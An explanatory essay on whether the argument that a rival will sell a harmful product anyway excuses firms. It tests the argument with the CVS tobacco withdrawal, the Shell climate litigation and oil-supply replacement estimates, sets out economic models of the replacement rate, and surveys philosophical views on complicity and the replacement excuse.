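# Whether competition erodes corporate restraint on harmful products

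## The claim that someone else will sell it, and how to test it

Companies sometimes give up profit because a product they sell hurts people. This *restraint* can mean refusing to sell the product, selling less of it, releasing it later, or making it safer than the law requires. The usual objection is that restraint achieves nothing, because a rival will supply the same harm. This *replaceability claim* is largely a claim of fact, so evidence can count for or against it. The person making it often has a financial stake in the answer.

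The pharmacy chain CVS faced the claim in February 2014, when it announced it would stop selling tobacco in its more than 7,600 American stores. In *CVS Caremark Quits for Good* (2014), the company conceded that "smokers will most likely simply go somewhere else to buy their cigarettes," but it hoped other retailers would follow.

The oil producer Shell uses the claim in its defence. Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, wants the courts to make Shell cut its emissions, including those from customers burning its fuel, by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030. Before the Dutch Supreme Court in May 2026, Shell's lawyer Freerk Vermeulen called supply restrictions on single companies "harmful and, at the very best, ineffective", as AFP reported in *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court* (2026).

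An arms maker that turns down a foreign government's order hears that the government will buy from a factory in another country. The economist Luigi Zingales used one such company, General Dynamics Land Systems-Canada, as an example in his 2019 lecture *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, which asked whether the pursuit of market value has any moral limit. An AI company that holds back a model, or spends extra months testing it, hears that a competitor will release something equivalent in the meantime.

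Some of these sellers are easier to replace than others. If one shop stops selling cigarettes, a smoker can buy the same brand at another shop that afternoon. A new supplier of armoured vehicles needs a production line and an export licence, and the most advanced AI models may have no equivalent yet.

### The terms

An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to a sale. The carbon dioxide from burning petrol is a standard example. Cigarettes are a less clear one, since most of the damage falls on the smoker and only part of it (second-hand smoke, medical bills that other people share) falls on third parties. The claim that someone else will sell the product works the same way whether the harm falls on the buyer or on third parties.

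The *counterfactual* is what would have happened had the firm acted otherwise. People easily confuse it with what happened before. The share of American adults who smoke fell from 43% in 1965 to 18% around the time of CVS's announcement, so a later fall in cigarette sales proves little unless we subtract the decline that would have happened anyway. The counterfactual also includes other products that customers might buy instead. In its judgment on Shell, The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) considered a customer who switches from coal to Shell's gas. Shell's reported emissions rise, but global emissions may fall because gas does less damage than the coal another supplier would have sold. In that case, Shell's restraint could increase carbon dioxide emissions.

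*Product-market competition* is rivalry between firms for the same customers. Economists measure it by the number of rivals, market shares, how easily new firms can enter, or profit margins. *Market power* is a firm's ability to keep its price above its cost without losing its customers. Both depend on the market in question. CVS was by far the largest of three big pharmacy chains, but only one of very many cigarette sellers. In a 2016 survey that asked 300 tobacco consumers where they would buy once CVS had stopped, 39% named petrol stations, 20% Walgreens and 20% Wal-Mart, according to CSP Daily News' *How Deep a Tobacco Hole Would Walgreens Leave?* A firm in that position may be able to use profits from the market where it is strong to cover the sales it gives up in the other.

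### Three claims in one sentence

"If we don't sell it, someone else will" can mean three different things. The first is the replaceability claim, that rivals would cause the same harm if the firm held back, so the total would not change. The second is that competition ruins firms that hold back, because they lose customers and then investors, and less careful firms take over the market. The third is that competition changes what people inside a firm are willing to do, so that managers who would once have refused a sale come to see it as ordinary business.

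Competition can replace the sales of a firm that drops a harmful product, ruin that firm, or weaken sellers' scruples, and each can happen without the others. Suppose a paint shop stops selling a toxic solvent that made up a sliver of its turnover, and every customer buys the same tin from the hardware store next door. Replacement is total, but the shop survives comfortably and nobody's scruples have changed. Now suppose instead that profits on the solvent had allowed the shop to match a discount chain's paint prices. Without them, it loses its paint customers to the chain and closes. The chain does not stock solvent and the former buyers go without, so competition has ruined the shop but replaced none of the harm. Or suppose the owner could stop at little cost, and the store next door already sells every tin it can get, so nobody would replace her sales. She keeps selling, to people she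 would once have turned away, because she has watched her neighbour do it for years.

In a press text about the Shell climate case, which Duurzaam Ondernemen published as *Shell hanteert afleidingsstrategie in cassatie Klimaatzaak*, Milieudefensie says Shell argues that an order to cut emissions would endanger energy supply, that it would leave total emissions unchanged because other companies would sell the oil and gas instead, and that it would damage Shell's competitive position. This is an opponent's summary of a legal brief and deserves some caution. But the first two arguments conflict, because there would be no shortage if other companies replaced everything Shell stopped selling. Both can hold only in part, when replacement is incomplete.

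Insurance Journal (2026) reports Shell's earlier argument that other producers could still meet demand, "albeit at a higher cost to consumers". Unless buyers ignore price altogether, they will buy somewhat less at the higher price, so some of the harm avoided when one company sells less will not return.

Courts have so far accepted the replaceability claim only narrowly. In 2021 a lower Dutch court ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45%. The Hague Court of Appeal overturned the order, partly because Shell could comply by no longer reselling fuel it buys from third parties, and other companies would take over that trade, leaving emissions unchanged (*Hague court denies claim for reduction in Shell's CO2 emissions*, 2024). That reasoning applies to reselling, and the law firm Stibbe points out in *No reduction order for Shell on appeal* that the court left room for a different answer on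 investment in new oil and gas fields, which tie the world to future supply. British courts expressly rejected the replaceability claim in a case about a coal mine at Whitehaven, according to *Corporate Climate Responsibility 2.0* by the law firm Hausfeld. The Dutch Supreme Court should rule on the Shell case in the first half of 2027.

### What happened when CVS stopped

CVS's withdrawal allows a more direct test, because researchers could track what its customers bought afterwards. Polinski, Howell and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of CVS Pharmacy's Discontinuance of Tobacco Sales on Cigarette Purchasing (2012–2014)*, followed 8,952 households that had bought cigarettes in the summer of 2014, just before CVS stopped selling them in September. They counted a household as having stopped if it then went six months without buying any. Of the 185 households that had bought cigarettes only at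 CVS, 31% stopped within the year, compared with 19% of the 8,314 that had bought only elsewhere. After adjustment for demographics and the amount each household had previously bought, the CVS-only group was 38% more likely to stop (confidence interval 6% to 81%). The 453 households that had used both CVS and other shops were no more likely to stop than anyone else.

The authors then compared 13 states in which CVS had at least 15% of the retail market with the three states in their data without CVS stores. They estimated that the withdrawal cut purchases in the 13 states by about 1% over eight months.

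So most of CVS's smokers do seem to have bought their cigarettes elsewhere, as the company predicted, and a minority did not. Even this conclusion is tentative, because CVS paid for the study and employed all its authors at the time. CVS also launched a large anti-smoking advertising campaign on the day it stopped selling cigarettes, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. And the state figures show no drop in September 2014 itself, only a gradual decline over the following months, which is odd if the cause was several thousand shops ending sales at once. When CVS released its own findings in 2015, Jeff Stier of the National Center for Public Policy Research objected that the chain had sold only a small percentage of the country's cigarettes, as Fortune (2015) reported. Still, the household result supports a small effect, which is hard to reconcile with the strict version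 of the claim, that restraint changes nothing.

The evidence is clearer on whether giving up tobacco ruins a seller. CVS gave up about $2 billion of its nearly $127 billion in annual sales, or 1.6%. By January 2016 its share price had risen by around 20% since the withdrawal, according to Consumerist's *Walgreens Refuses To Kick Its Cigarette Habit* (2016). A firm heading for ruin does not usually see such a rise, though nobody has shown that the withdrawal caused it.

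The Washington Times (2014) relayed a version of the ruin argument on behalf of CVS's rivals, that Walgreen, with $72 billion in sales, and Rite Aid, with around $25.5 billion, could not absorb the loss of tobacco sales as easily as CVS. This may be right, but total sales cannot establish it. One would need to know how much of each chain's profit came from tobacco and from the other things smokers buy while in the shop. The CVS figures have no bearing on whether competition changes what people are willing to do.

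### Why a company should care about the answer

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales (2017) disagree with Milton Friedman's view that a company should make as much money as it can within the rules. They argue that it should serve its shareholders' welfare, including their ethical concerns. In their example, a company can earn $150 while causing $60 of pollution damage to others, or earn $100 cleanly, and a shareholder who cares enough about pollution votes for the $100. That vote makes sense only if it prevents enough of the damage. If a rival steps in and causes a third of it, the company gives up $50 to prevent $40 of harm, and even a shareholder who values a stranger's dollar as much as her own should vote for the $150.

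Hart and Zingales also describe how a firm can lose its restraint without competition for its customers. A bidder who cares only about money offers slightly more than the company is worth if it stays clean. Each shareholder sells because she thinks her few shares won't decide the outcome, even if most shareholders would have voted against the bid. Hart and Zingales think American takeover law has made this less of a danger, but the possibility is still a reason to check whether a firm that blames its competitors is actually responding to its investors.

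### The questions, in order

Anyone judging the claim in a particular case, whether a director, employee, investor or official, does best to answer the questions in order, because each answer determines how much the next question matters.

1. How much of the withheld supply would other suppliers make up? The answer is a share between 0 and 1, the *replacement rate* (R), and the net effect on harm depends on R and on how harmful the replacement is. The best evidence is total sales across all sellers, compared with places or periods that the decision did not touch. Failing that, a judge can look at rivals' spare capacity and at how strongly buyers respond to price. For an unreleased AI model there are no sales to compare, and the nearest substitute is an estimate of how far behind the other developers are. A seller's own forecast is worth little without figures behind it.

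2. If R is close to 1, does that excuse the seller? To justify a sale by saying that someone else would make it is the *replacement excuse*, and sales data cannot settle whether it is a good one. Hart and Zingales run into the problem when they imagine a clean firm that loses its whole market to a dirtier rival, and they leave it open. It calls for moral argument. Where R turns out to be well below 1, the excuse has already lost its factual premise.

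3. What would restraint cost the firm, and could the firm bear it? This needs the product's share of profit (turnover can mislead), the price gap that a safer version would open up, and the record of firms that have tried. Managers' predictions of ruin are weak evidence, since they have every reason to overstate.

4. Has competition changed what people in the firm are willing to do? Company accounts will not show it. Experiments can vary the competition that participants face and record how they behave, and inspection records can reveal whether violations rose in places where competition did. It is also worth asking the reverse, whether firms with market power spend their cushion on safety or simply keep it.

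5. If the firm gives the business up, where does the business go? A firm can close an operation, sell it, or keep it and run it more carefully. A sale may only move the harm to another operator, which is called *leakage*. The evidence to look for is how the mine, plant or product line performed under its next owner, set against how it would probably have performed under the old one.

6. Will anyone else act on the decision? Employees may refuse to do the work, and rivals may copy the restraint. Here a judge needs dates, together with some sign that the first firm's example moved the others. CVS had hoped for imitation, and eight senators wrote to Walgreens and Rite Aid to urge it. Five years later both chains were still selling cigarettes, as Wahba reported in *Why Can't Drugstores Quit Cigarettes?* (2019). They had recently raised their minimum age for tobacco sales from 18 to 21, but they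 did so soon after the Food and Drug Administration had named both among 15 large retailers selling cigarettes to minors, so the regulator has a better claim to that change than CVS does.

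## Estimating how much of the withdrawn supply rivals replace

When one of many sellers withdraws, its former customers turn to the others and the price rises a little. The higher price leads the remaining sellers to produce more and some buyers to buy less. The replacement rate R depends on the relative strength of these two responses.

### A small seller among many

Economists measure the two responses with elasticities. The supply elasticity, Es, is the percentage by which sellers raise output when the price rises by 1%. The demand elasticity, Ed, is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases for the same price rise. Ed is positive here, although economists usually write the demand elasticity as a negative number.

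Suppose a firm that supplies 1% of a market stops. If the price rises by x%, rivals add Es × x and buyers give up Ed × x. Together these must fill the 1% gap, so x = 1 / (Es + Ed), and the rivals' share of the gap is

R = Es / (Es + Ed)

If a firm withdraws the 100 units it sold in a market of 10,000, and Es = 0.5 and Ed = 0.3, the price rises by 1.25% and R is 0.625. Rivals add 62.5 units, so total purchases fall by 37.5.

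Rivals replace all of the withdrawn supply (R = 1) only if they can expand without limit at the current price, or if buyers buy the same amount at any price. Cigarette retailing comes close to full replacement, because any petrol station can order more cartons at the same wholesale price. R is 0 if rivals cannot expand at all.

### A few large sellers

The formula assumes that each seller takes the market price as given. But a firm with only two or three competitors knows that its own output moves the price. The standard model of this case is the Cournot model, in which each firm chooses its output based on what the others produce, and the price falls in a straight line as total output grows.

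Take n identical firms with the same constant cost per unit, and let M be the amount buyers would want if the price only just covered that cost. A firm earns most by supplying half of whatever the others leave of M. When all n firms do this, each produces M / (n + 1). If one leaves, each of the others produces M / n. The leaver withdrew M / (n + 1), the other n − 1 firms together add (n − 1) × M / (n(n + 1)), and dividing the second amount by the first gives

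R = 1 − 1/n

If M is 120, three firms produce 30 each. After one leaves, the other two produce 40 each, so they replace 20 of the lost 30 and R is two-thirds. R is one-half if the market starts with two firms and 0.9 if it starts with ten. Rivals replace the same share of the cut when a firm stays in the market but commits to selling less.

If these firms took the price as given, their constant costs would make R equal to 1. R is lower here because the survivors hold back some output to keep the price up. Its exact value depends on the straight-line demand, but Polo (2016), in *Entry Games and Free Entry Equilibria*, shows that across a wide range of models with identical firms, each firm produces less when there are more of them. Survivors therefore produce more after a rival exits in those models too.

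Rivals also earn more, which may attract new firms. Anderson, Erkal and Piccinin (2019), in *Aggregative Games and Oligopoly Theory*, studied a family of models that includes Cournot's and found that free entry "completely undoes short-run effects on the aggregate." In Cournot's model the aggregate is total output, so R rises to 1 in the long run.

That result holds only if potential entrants are so small and numerous that the market can always attract exactly the right amount of new output. Real entrants are often large. In the example with M = 120, if the price falls by $1 for each extra unit sold, each of the three firms earns $900 before fixed costs. When one leaves, a newcomer could expect the same $900. If setting up costs $800, someone enters and R is 1, but if it costs $1,000, nobody enters and R stays at two-thirds. This can happen even though the firm that left may have been profitable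 for years, because it paid its set-up costs long ago.

### Products that are not identical

*Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios* (Conlon and Mortimer, 2021) defines the *diversion ratio* between two products as the share of customers leaving one after a price rise who switch to the other. Others buy none of the competing products, which economists call choosing the outside good.

Suppose a company withdraws a product with 100 customers. Of these, 45 switch to brand A, 25 switch to brand B and 30 stop buying this kind of product. If A and B can serve the new customers without raising prices, R is 0.7. If they have to raise prices, some of their existing customers will stop buying and R will be lower.

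Estimates of how much rivals replace depend on whether researchers study a price rise or a withdrawal. A small price rise drives away only the customers who cared least about the product, whereas a withdrawal affects all of them. Using a well-known set of data on American car sales, Conlon and Mortimer found that the share of a model's lost customers who bought none of the other models was around 30% lower when the model disappeared than when its price rose slightly. Using the price-rise figure to judge a withdrawal would therefore overstate the harm averted. When the UK's Competition and Markets Authority reviews retail mergers, it asks shoppers where they would go if the store closed. Answers to that kind of question are a better guide to the effect of a complete withdrawal.

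Market shares are an imperfect shortcut for this estimate. As *Diversion and the Use of Second-Choice Data*, a set of slides from the US Federal Trade Commission's 2022 economics conference, notes, firms in the same market are not all equally good substitutes, and some firms outside it may compete too.

The CVS study provides a rough diversion ratio. Households that had bought cigarettes only at CVS quit at a higher rate than those that had never bought them there, and the gap suggests that about 12 in 100 of the CVS-only households stopped buying cigarettes because of the withdrawal. That would put R near 0.88 for those households. R was probably higher for CVS's cigarette sales as a whole, since many of its smokers already bought cigarettes at other shops.

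### How harmful the replacement is

R counts units, and a rival's unit may do more or less damage. If a firm withdraws q units that each do harm h_own, and rivals' replacements each do harm h_rival, then

Harm averted = q × (h_own − R × h_rival)

With q = 100, h_own = 1 and R = 0.625, restraint averts 37.5 units of harm if the rivals' product is equally harmful. If it is twice as harmful, restraint adds 25 units, since 100 × (1 − 1.25) = −25. Restraint breaks even when the rivals' product is 1/R times as harmful, which is 1.6 times here.

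A careful firm can increase total harm by leaving a market to careless rivals, but only if their products are harmful enough. If rivals replace 90% of the withdrawn supply (R = 0.9), their products need to be only about 11% more harmful than the firm's for withdrawal to increase harm. At R = 0.4, they must be more than two and a half times as harmful. A firm that defends staying in the market by pointing to its higher standards therefore needs evidence on both R and the difference in standards.

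Buyers who leave the market may switch to another harmful product, as when a customer who loses Shell's gas burns coal instead. In the earlier example, 37.5 units of demand disappear. If half of that demand moves to a product one-third as harmful, the switch causes 6.25 units of harm and the benefit falls to 31.25.

### Estimates for oil

Economists have studied replacement more closely in the oil market than in most others. When a well in New Mexico closes, nobody can identify the barrels that other producers pump in response, as Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023) note in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*. Estimates therefore generally come from models, and they differ mainly because researchers use different elasticities.

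*How limiting oil production could help California meet its climate goals* (2018), a brief from the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI), estimates that for each barrel California left in the ground, other producers would pump an extra 0.4 to 0.8 barrels. The lower figure assumes a supply elasticity (Es) of 0.2 and a demand elasticity (Ed) of 0.3, and the upper figure assumes Es = 1 and Ed = 0.25. Burning a barrel releases about 400 kg of carbon dioxide, so each barrel withheld would prevent 80 to 240 kg of emissions. If California withheld half its output, about 100 million barrels a year, global emissions would fall by 8 to 24 million tonnes a year. *Limiting fossil fuel production as the next big step in climate policy* (Erickson, Lazarus and Piggot, 2018), published later that year, also concluded that limits on Californian production could cut global emissions substantially.

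SEI compared its range with those of other researchers, including the US Department of the Interior and the consultancy ICF, and found that the estimates centred on an R of 0.5. One of the six studies in the comparison was SEI's own earlier work, so the agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it appears.

The brief also shows that the benefit of withholding oil depends on how much harm the rival's oil does. Counting extraction, refining, transport and burning, a barrel from California's three most productive fields causes 650 to 725 kg of emissions, compared with 493 kg for a barrel of Saudi crude. The California figures are higher because producers there use a lot of energy to force the oil out with steam. If Saudi Arabia replaced every barrel from Midway-Sunset, the dirtiest of the three fields, R would be 1, but each barrel withheld would still prevent about 230 kg of emissions.

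Prest and colleagues drew on more of the literature, with 21 estimates of Ed averaging 0.33 and nine of Es averaging 0.42. These averages give an R (which they call "market leakage") of 0.56. To reflect the disagreement among studies, they drew pairs of estimates at random 10,000 times and got an average R of 0.57. Pairing the lowest supply estimate with the highest demand estimate would give 0.32, and the opposite pairing would give 0.82.

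They then added emissions data for 586 oil and gas fields. An average barrel causes 520 kg of emissions over its life, and withholding it prevents about 220 kg, with a 95% range of 30 to 450. A barrel from the Canadian oil sands causes 650 kg, and withholding it prevents about 350 kg if average oil replaces it, or 280 kg if other oil from the sands does. Emissions fell in 98.68% of 1.53 million simulations that varied which oil was withheld and which replaced it.

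That last figure is less decisive than it sounds. In the model, R always lies between 0 and 1, so withholding oil can raise emissions only if dirtier oil replaces it, and most oils have fairly similar emissions. Light oil, for instance, causes 500 kg of emissions, and even if the oil sands supplied all the replacement, R would have to exceed 0.77 for total emissions to rise. The simulations are therefore better evidence of how much emissions fall than of whether they fall.

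The main uncertainty is how the big producers would respond. If Saudi Arabia or the OPEC cartel always pumped enough to hold the price steady, R would be 1. SEI considers this a very strong assumption because OPEC has lost much of its power to enforce production quotas. When a critic called the Californian estimate an unrealistic computer simulation of Saudi decisions, Erickson (2018) replied that it was a simple ratio of elasticities. That is correct, but the supply elasticity in that ratio still depends on an assumption about what Saudi Arabia will do.

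For a small oil producer, a reasonable range for R is 0.4 to 0.8, with a central value a little above 0.5. R should be close to 1 for a company that only resells other producers' oil, as Shell does in part of its business, because those producers would keep pumping if the company stopped.

### When replacement takes time

These estimates describe the market after everyone has adjusted, which can take years. Suppose a firm withdraws 100 units a year and rivals replace none in the first year, half in the second and all from the third. R is 1 in the long run, but the withdrawal still prevents 150 units of sales. In general, the reduction each year is q × (1 − R), using that year's R and adjusting if the rivals' product is more or less harmful.

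A firm that postpones a new product can use a simpler rule. The product's arrival on the market is delayed by the firm's wait or its lead over its nearest rival, whichever is shorter. If the firm waits twelve months and the rival is five months behind, the product reaches the public five months later than it otherwise would have. The case for holding back an AI model therefore depends heavily on the developer's lead.

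Whether a delay prevents harm or only postpones it depends on the product. A worker who avoids a toxic solvent for two years has two years less exposure. If people will eventually burn the same oil, a pause mostly postpones the harm. The delay can still help if regulators use it to write a rule or engineers use it to make the product safer.

R may not be low in the short run, even if rivals respond slowly. Prest and colleagues note that over a few months the elasticities of both supply and demand for oil tend to be small, often indistinguishable from zero. If both were 0.05, R would still be a half, and withdrawing 1% of supply would raise the price by 10%. Traders can also cover a gap from storage before anyone drills a new well.

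In the economist Harold Hotelling's 1931 model, owners of a finite mineral resource eventually extract all of it, and the price affects only when they do so. Rivals who pump more today have less to pump later, so long-run R is zero. Prest and colleagues reject this conclusion for oil, because the model has weak empirical support and cheap alternatives may leave some oil in the ground for good.

### What keeps R below 1

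In a market without good elasticity estimates, someone judging the claim can look for obstacles that would stop rivals from expanding. A lack of spare capacity is the easiest to check for. A factory running one shift a day can add a second within weeks, while one that already runs around the clock needs new buildings and machines to produce more. Where only a large plant can produce cheaply, a newcomer must win many customers to break even, so it may stay out, like the entrant facing $1,000 in set-up costs.

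A patent can hold R near zero until it expires if no close substitute exists, provided the owner does not license or sell it. Scarce skill is less dependable. If only a few dozen people know how to run a process, rivals will struggle to expand, but a firm that closes its operation and dismisses its specialists has just released the people its rivals need. (A firm that sells the whole operation as a going concern may have withdrawn nothing at all.)

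Some customers will buy a risky product only from a company they trust. If that company leaves, they buy nothing, which raises diversion to the outside good. Law can lower or raise R. It lowers R when, for example, a rival can't take over an arms order because it can't get an export licence. But if a regulator caps total sales and reassigns unused permits to other firms that want them, R is 1, no matter how scarce the skills or factories are.

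A firm can also lower R by reducing demand, as CVS tried to do with its anti-smoking campaign. Brian Prest's *Partners, Not Rivals*, published by Resources for the Future, shows that cutting supply and demand by equal amounts can eliminate replacement, because the price does not rise and rivals have no reason to produce more. Governments can reduce demand with fuel-economy rules, but a single company usually has less influence over what people want to buy.

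### Common mistakes

Companies that want credit for restraint tend to assume that R is 0, so they count everything they no longer sell as harm averted. For an average barrel of oil, they would claim 520 kg when the better estimate is 220 kg. They may also count sales they were about to lose anyway. Californian oil output was already falling by 2% to 3% a year, so a producer prevents no harm by closing an exhausted well.

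Companies that want to keep selling tend to assume that R is 1. In some retail markets that is nearly right. In the oil market, R would be 1 only if buyers ignored price or rivals could expand without limit at the current price. People overlook the price rise that a withdrawal causes because it is too small to notice. If Es is 0.5 and Ed is 0.3, a firm with 0.01% of the market raises the price by about 0.0125% when it leaves. But every buyer faces that rise, and their tiny cutbacks add up to 37.5 units for every 100 withdrawn.

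Using the wrong elasticity can distort the estimate as much as ignoring elasticity altogether. Crude oil makes up about half the pump price of petrol, so a 10% rise in crude raises the pump price by only about 5%, and demand for crude is about half as responsive as demand for petrol. Using a petrol elasticity of 0.66 instead of 0.33 for crude would give an R of 0.39 when the correct value is 0.56. Figures for a single country can also mislead. American shale producers respond to price more than most, so using their elasticity would overstate R for the world.

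Rivals often expand by building whole plants, so a small firm may wrongly assume that withdrawing 100 units could never trigger a new one. Suppose rivals build a 1,000-unit plant for every 1,600 units that other sellers withdraw. A firm that withdraws 100 units without knowing how close the market is to that threshold has a 1 in 16 chance of triggering a plant. If it does, total sales rise by 900 units. Otherwise, they fall by 100. On average, sales fall by 37.5 units, which matches the formula's result when R is 0.625.

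The firm's decision changes the total in every one of those cases, usually for the better but occasionally much for the worse. A firm with more specific information should use it to estimate R. If a rival has already committed to a plant with spare capacity, R may be close to 1 for the next few years, but it may be close to 0 if the last plant has only just filled up.

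## Whether certain replacement would excuse the supplier

Suppose a company knows that rivals would replace every unit it withheld (R is 1) and that their product does just as much harm. If it refuses to sell, the same harm happens anyway. Its shareholders lose a profit that the rivals' shareholders gain, and its workers may lose jobs that open up elsewhere. Consequentialists judge an act by comparing the outcomes with and without it. They would see little difference here, so they would let the company sell.

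The argument makes selling permissible but not obligatory, since selling only determines which company gets the profit. A company that claims it ought to sell needs a further reason, such as that it would put the money to better use than its rival would.

### George and the weapons laboratory

Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism for and against*, imagined George, an unemployed chemist in poor health with small children. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that if George refuses, the laboratory will still carry on, and the job will go to a man who would push the research harder.

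Utilitarians, who are consequentialists concerned with happiness, would tell George to take the job. Williams thinks they are wrong. On their view, George is as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does himself, a doctrine Williams calls *negative responsibility*. George must also treat his opposition to these weapons as one preference among many, and drop it because another chemist's ambitions make refusing the job worse overall. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity, by which he means the connection between a person's deepest commitments and his actions.

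Williams did not think that integrity always outweighs other considerations. In his other example, soldiers are about to shoot twenty prisoners, and their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim, a visiting botanist, shoots one himself. Williams thought Jim should probably accept.

A company whose rival is no worse can refuse more easily than George or Jim. George's refusal slightly increases the danger from the weapons, and Jim's would lead to nineteen more deaths. The company's refusal leaves its victims neither better nor worse off, and harms only the people who lose income.

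### What else the choice changes

Jonathan Glover examined the excuse that someone else would do it anyway in a 1975 essay, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. His main cases are a scientist who works on chemical weapons and British arms supplies to South Africa. Few people would accept the excuse from a hired killer or from the South African police's chief torturer, but Glover notes that it would cover both, since someone will always take those jobs.

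Glover nevertheless thinks consequentialists find the excuse "someone else will do it" hard to answer, and he looks for a reply they could accept. Even if someone else would cause the same harm, taking the job and refusing it may not have equally good results overall. A scientist who refuses weapons work can look for more useful research, which the other applicants might never have considered. His refusal may slightly lower the standing of such work among colleagues who respect him, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and plans to work slowly, he has to deceive his employer every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life.

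A company can make the same comparison, but it has to count its rival's engineers as well as its own. If it turns down an arms order, its engineers are free to build tractors. The rival that accepts the order has to take engineers off something else, perhaps also tractors. The benefit of refusing is only the difference between what the two firms would otherwise have made.

Glover admits that side effects will not always be reason enough to refuse. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects, for example, may have no good consequentialist reason to refuse. A small parts maker with one factory and one customer could be in the same position.

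### Harms that several suppliers make certain

Two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each gunman can truthfully say that his shot made no difference. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit used a case like this to argue that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if the act alone changes nothing. To exclude bystanders, he counted only the acts of the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

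Parfit's principle fits a case where two factories each release enough toxin to poison a river, which philosophers call *overdetermination*. It fits replacement less neatly, because the rival has not sold anything yet. The rival is more like a second gunman who would have fired if the first had missed, a case philosophers call *preemption*. The principle covers preemption only if being ready to supply counts as something the rival does. That seems fair for a rival that has bid for the same contract, but less so for one that might have bid.

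*Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) raises another difficulty about how a group's duty applies to one of its members. Two arms makers may together have a duty to refuse an order, but if one is certain to accept, it is unclear what that duty requires of the other.

Parfit showed that dividing the harm equally between the suppliers gives the wrong answer. Suppose five people save 25 lives when four of them would have been enough. If each takes credit for five lives, the fifth rescuer will think it better to stay than to leave and save one other person who will otherwise die. If there were two suppliers, a company that divided the harm this way would claim that its refusal prevented half of it, when it prevented none.

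### Acts too small to matter

Companies also say their contribution is too small to count. Glover treats this as a separate argument, because a small difference is still a difference. In his example, a hundred bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a plate of a hundred beans. A week later the bandits feel guilty, so each takes one bean from every plate instead. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but all the plates are empty again. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the damage.

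Kagan deals with smallness by calculating expected harm, the same reasoning used earlier for rivals that expand by building whole plants. If a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25, a shopper who does not know where she falls in the sequence has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more birds to be raised and slaughtered. The expected harm is 1/25 × 25, or one chicken. In general, if n acts together cause harm B and one of them triggers all of it, each has an expected harm of B/n.

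The philosopher Mark Budolfson objects that the chance in a real supply chain is often far lower than this average. Shops keep spare stock and throw some of it away, so small changes in sales may never affect the farm. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, the expected harm would fall to 0.025 of a chicken, and the pleasure of the meal might outweigh it. Kagan's defenders reply that total production does respond to total sales, so a shopper with no special knowledge of her own purchase should still use the average.

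Julia Nefsky, another critic, argues that a threshold does not guarantee that the expected harm exceeds the benefit. She also doubts that every such harm has a threshold. Kagan adapts an example of Parfit's in which a thousand people each control a switch on a torture machine, and no single switch makes a difference the victim can feel. He thinks some switch must still change what the victim would report. Nefsky thinks the pain could build up without any single switch changing the report.

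These arguments don't work against a company that knows R is 1. Kagan imagines a light on the butcher's counter that shows green whenever the next purchase cannot trigger an order. A company certain that it would be replaced is like a customer who sees the green light. Few companies can be that certain. A company that sees a 95% chance of full replacement and a 5% chance of none should expect its refusal to prevent, on average, 5% of the harm.

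### Taking part in someone else's wrong

Many philosophers who reject consequentialism think we have stronger reasons not to do harm than to prevent it. On their view, a hired killer does wrong even if another killer was waiting, because he is the one who kills. Glover is sceptical of the distinction between doing harm and failing to prevent it. Williams thinks the distinction generally matters a great deal but is overridden in very hard cases. He relies instead on the difference between a person's own projects and other people's.

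The distinction is also harder to apply to a supplier, because someone else usually does the damage with the product. A shell maker, for example, does not fire the shells, so if it does wrong, the wrong is probably *complicity*, or taking part in what another person does.

In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally take part in it, however little difference their part makes. Thousands of airmen took part in the bombing of Dresden in 1945, and the city would have burned even without any one of them. Kutz holds each of them accountable because each set out to do his share. By this standard, a company that develops nerve gas to a ministry's specification intentionally takes part in the ministry's project. A steelmaker probably doesn't, even if it knows that some of its metal ends up in shell casings.

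Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) that someone can be complicit in a wrong without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose. They treat a knowing contribution to the wrong as a reason against an act, and the reason is stronger when the wrong is more serious or the contribution more central. Other reasons can outweigh it, as they may for an aid agency that feeds refugees in a camp controlled by a militia. On this account the steelmaker is complicit. Easy replacement arguably makes its contribution less central, which would reduce its complicity but not remove it.

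A supplier can be complicit only in someone else's wrongdoing, so complicity is a stronger objection to selling arms to a brutal government than to selling cigarettes. An adult who smokes alone wrongs nobody, so anyone who thinks the tobacco company does wrong has to find the fault in the company's own conduct, such as how it exploits addiction.

### Taking a harmful job to do it better

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) argues from replaceability that taking a harmful job is sometimes better than taking a harmless one. He imagines Sophie, who becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company so that she can give much of her salary to charity. If she turned the job down, someone who cared less about the climate would take it. Nobody is worse off because she accepts, the charity's beneficiaries are better off, and she may find ways to cut emissions.

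His other example, a trader who speculates in wheat, is harder to defend. She may hurt different people from those her replacement would have hurt, so some people are worse off because of her. MacAskill still defends her if the harm is an unintended side effect, and if she either does less damage than her replacement or does far more good with her donations than harm with her trades. He cites Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately kept them inefficient, and spent the profits on saving 1,200 Jews. MacAskill does not extend the argument to hit men or concentration camp guards, whose careers he calls "reprehensible".

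Companies that stay in a harmful trade sometimes similarly argue that a less careful firm would take their place. If the rival would be no worse, that argument fails, and the company's only remaining justification is the good it does with its profits. Sophie gives her profits away, but most companies pay theirs to shareholders, as the rival would.

Sophie also fills a post that exists whether or not she applies, but a company that enters a market usually adds to total supply. R can therefore be well below 1 for the company even when someone else would certainly take each job inside it. Schindler's method would also be hard to copy in a competitive market, because customers would move their orders from a deliberately inefficient factory to an efficient one.

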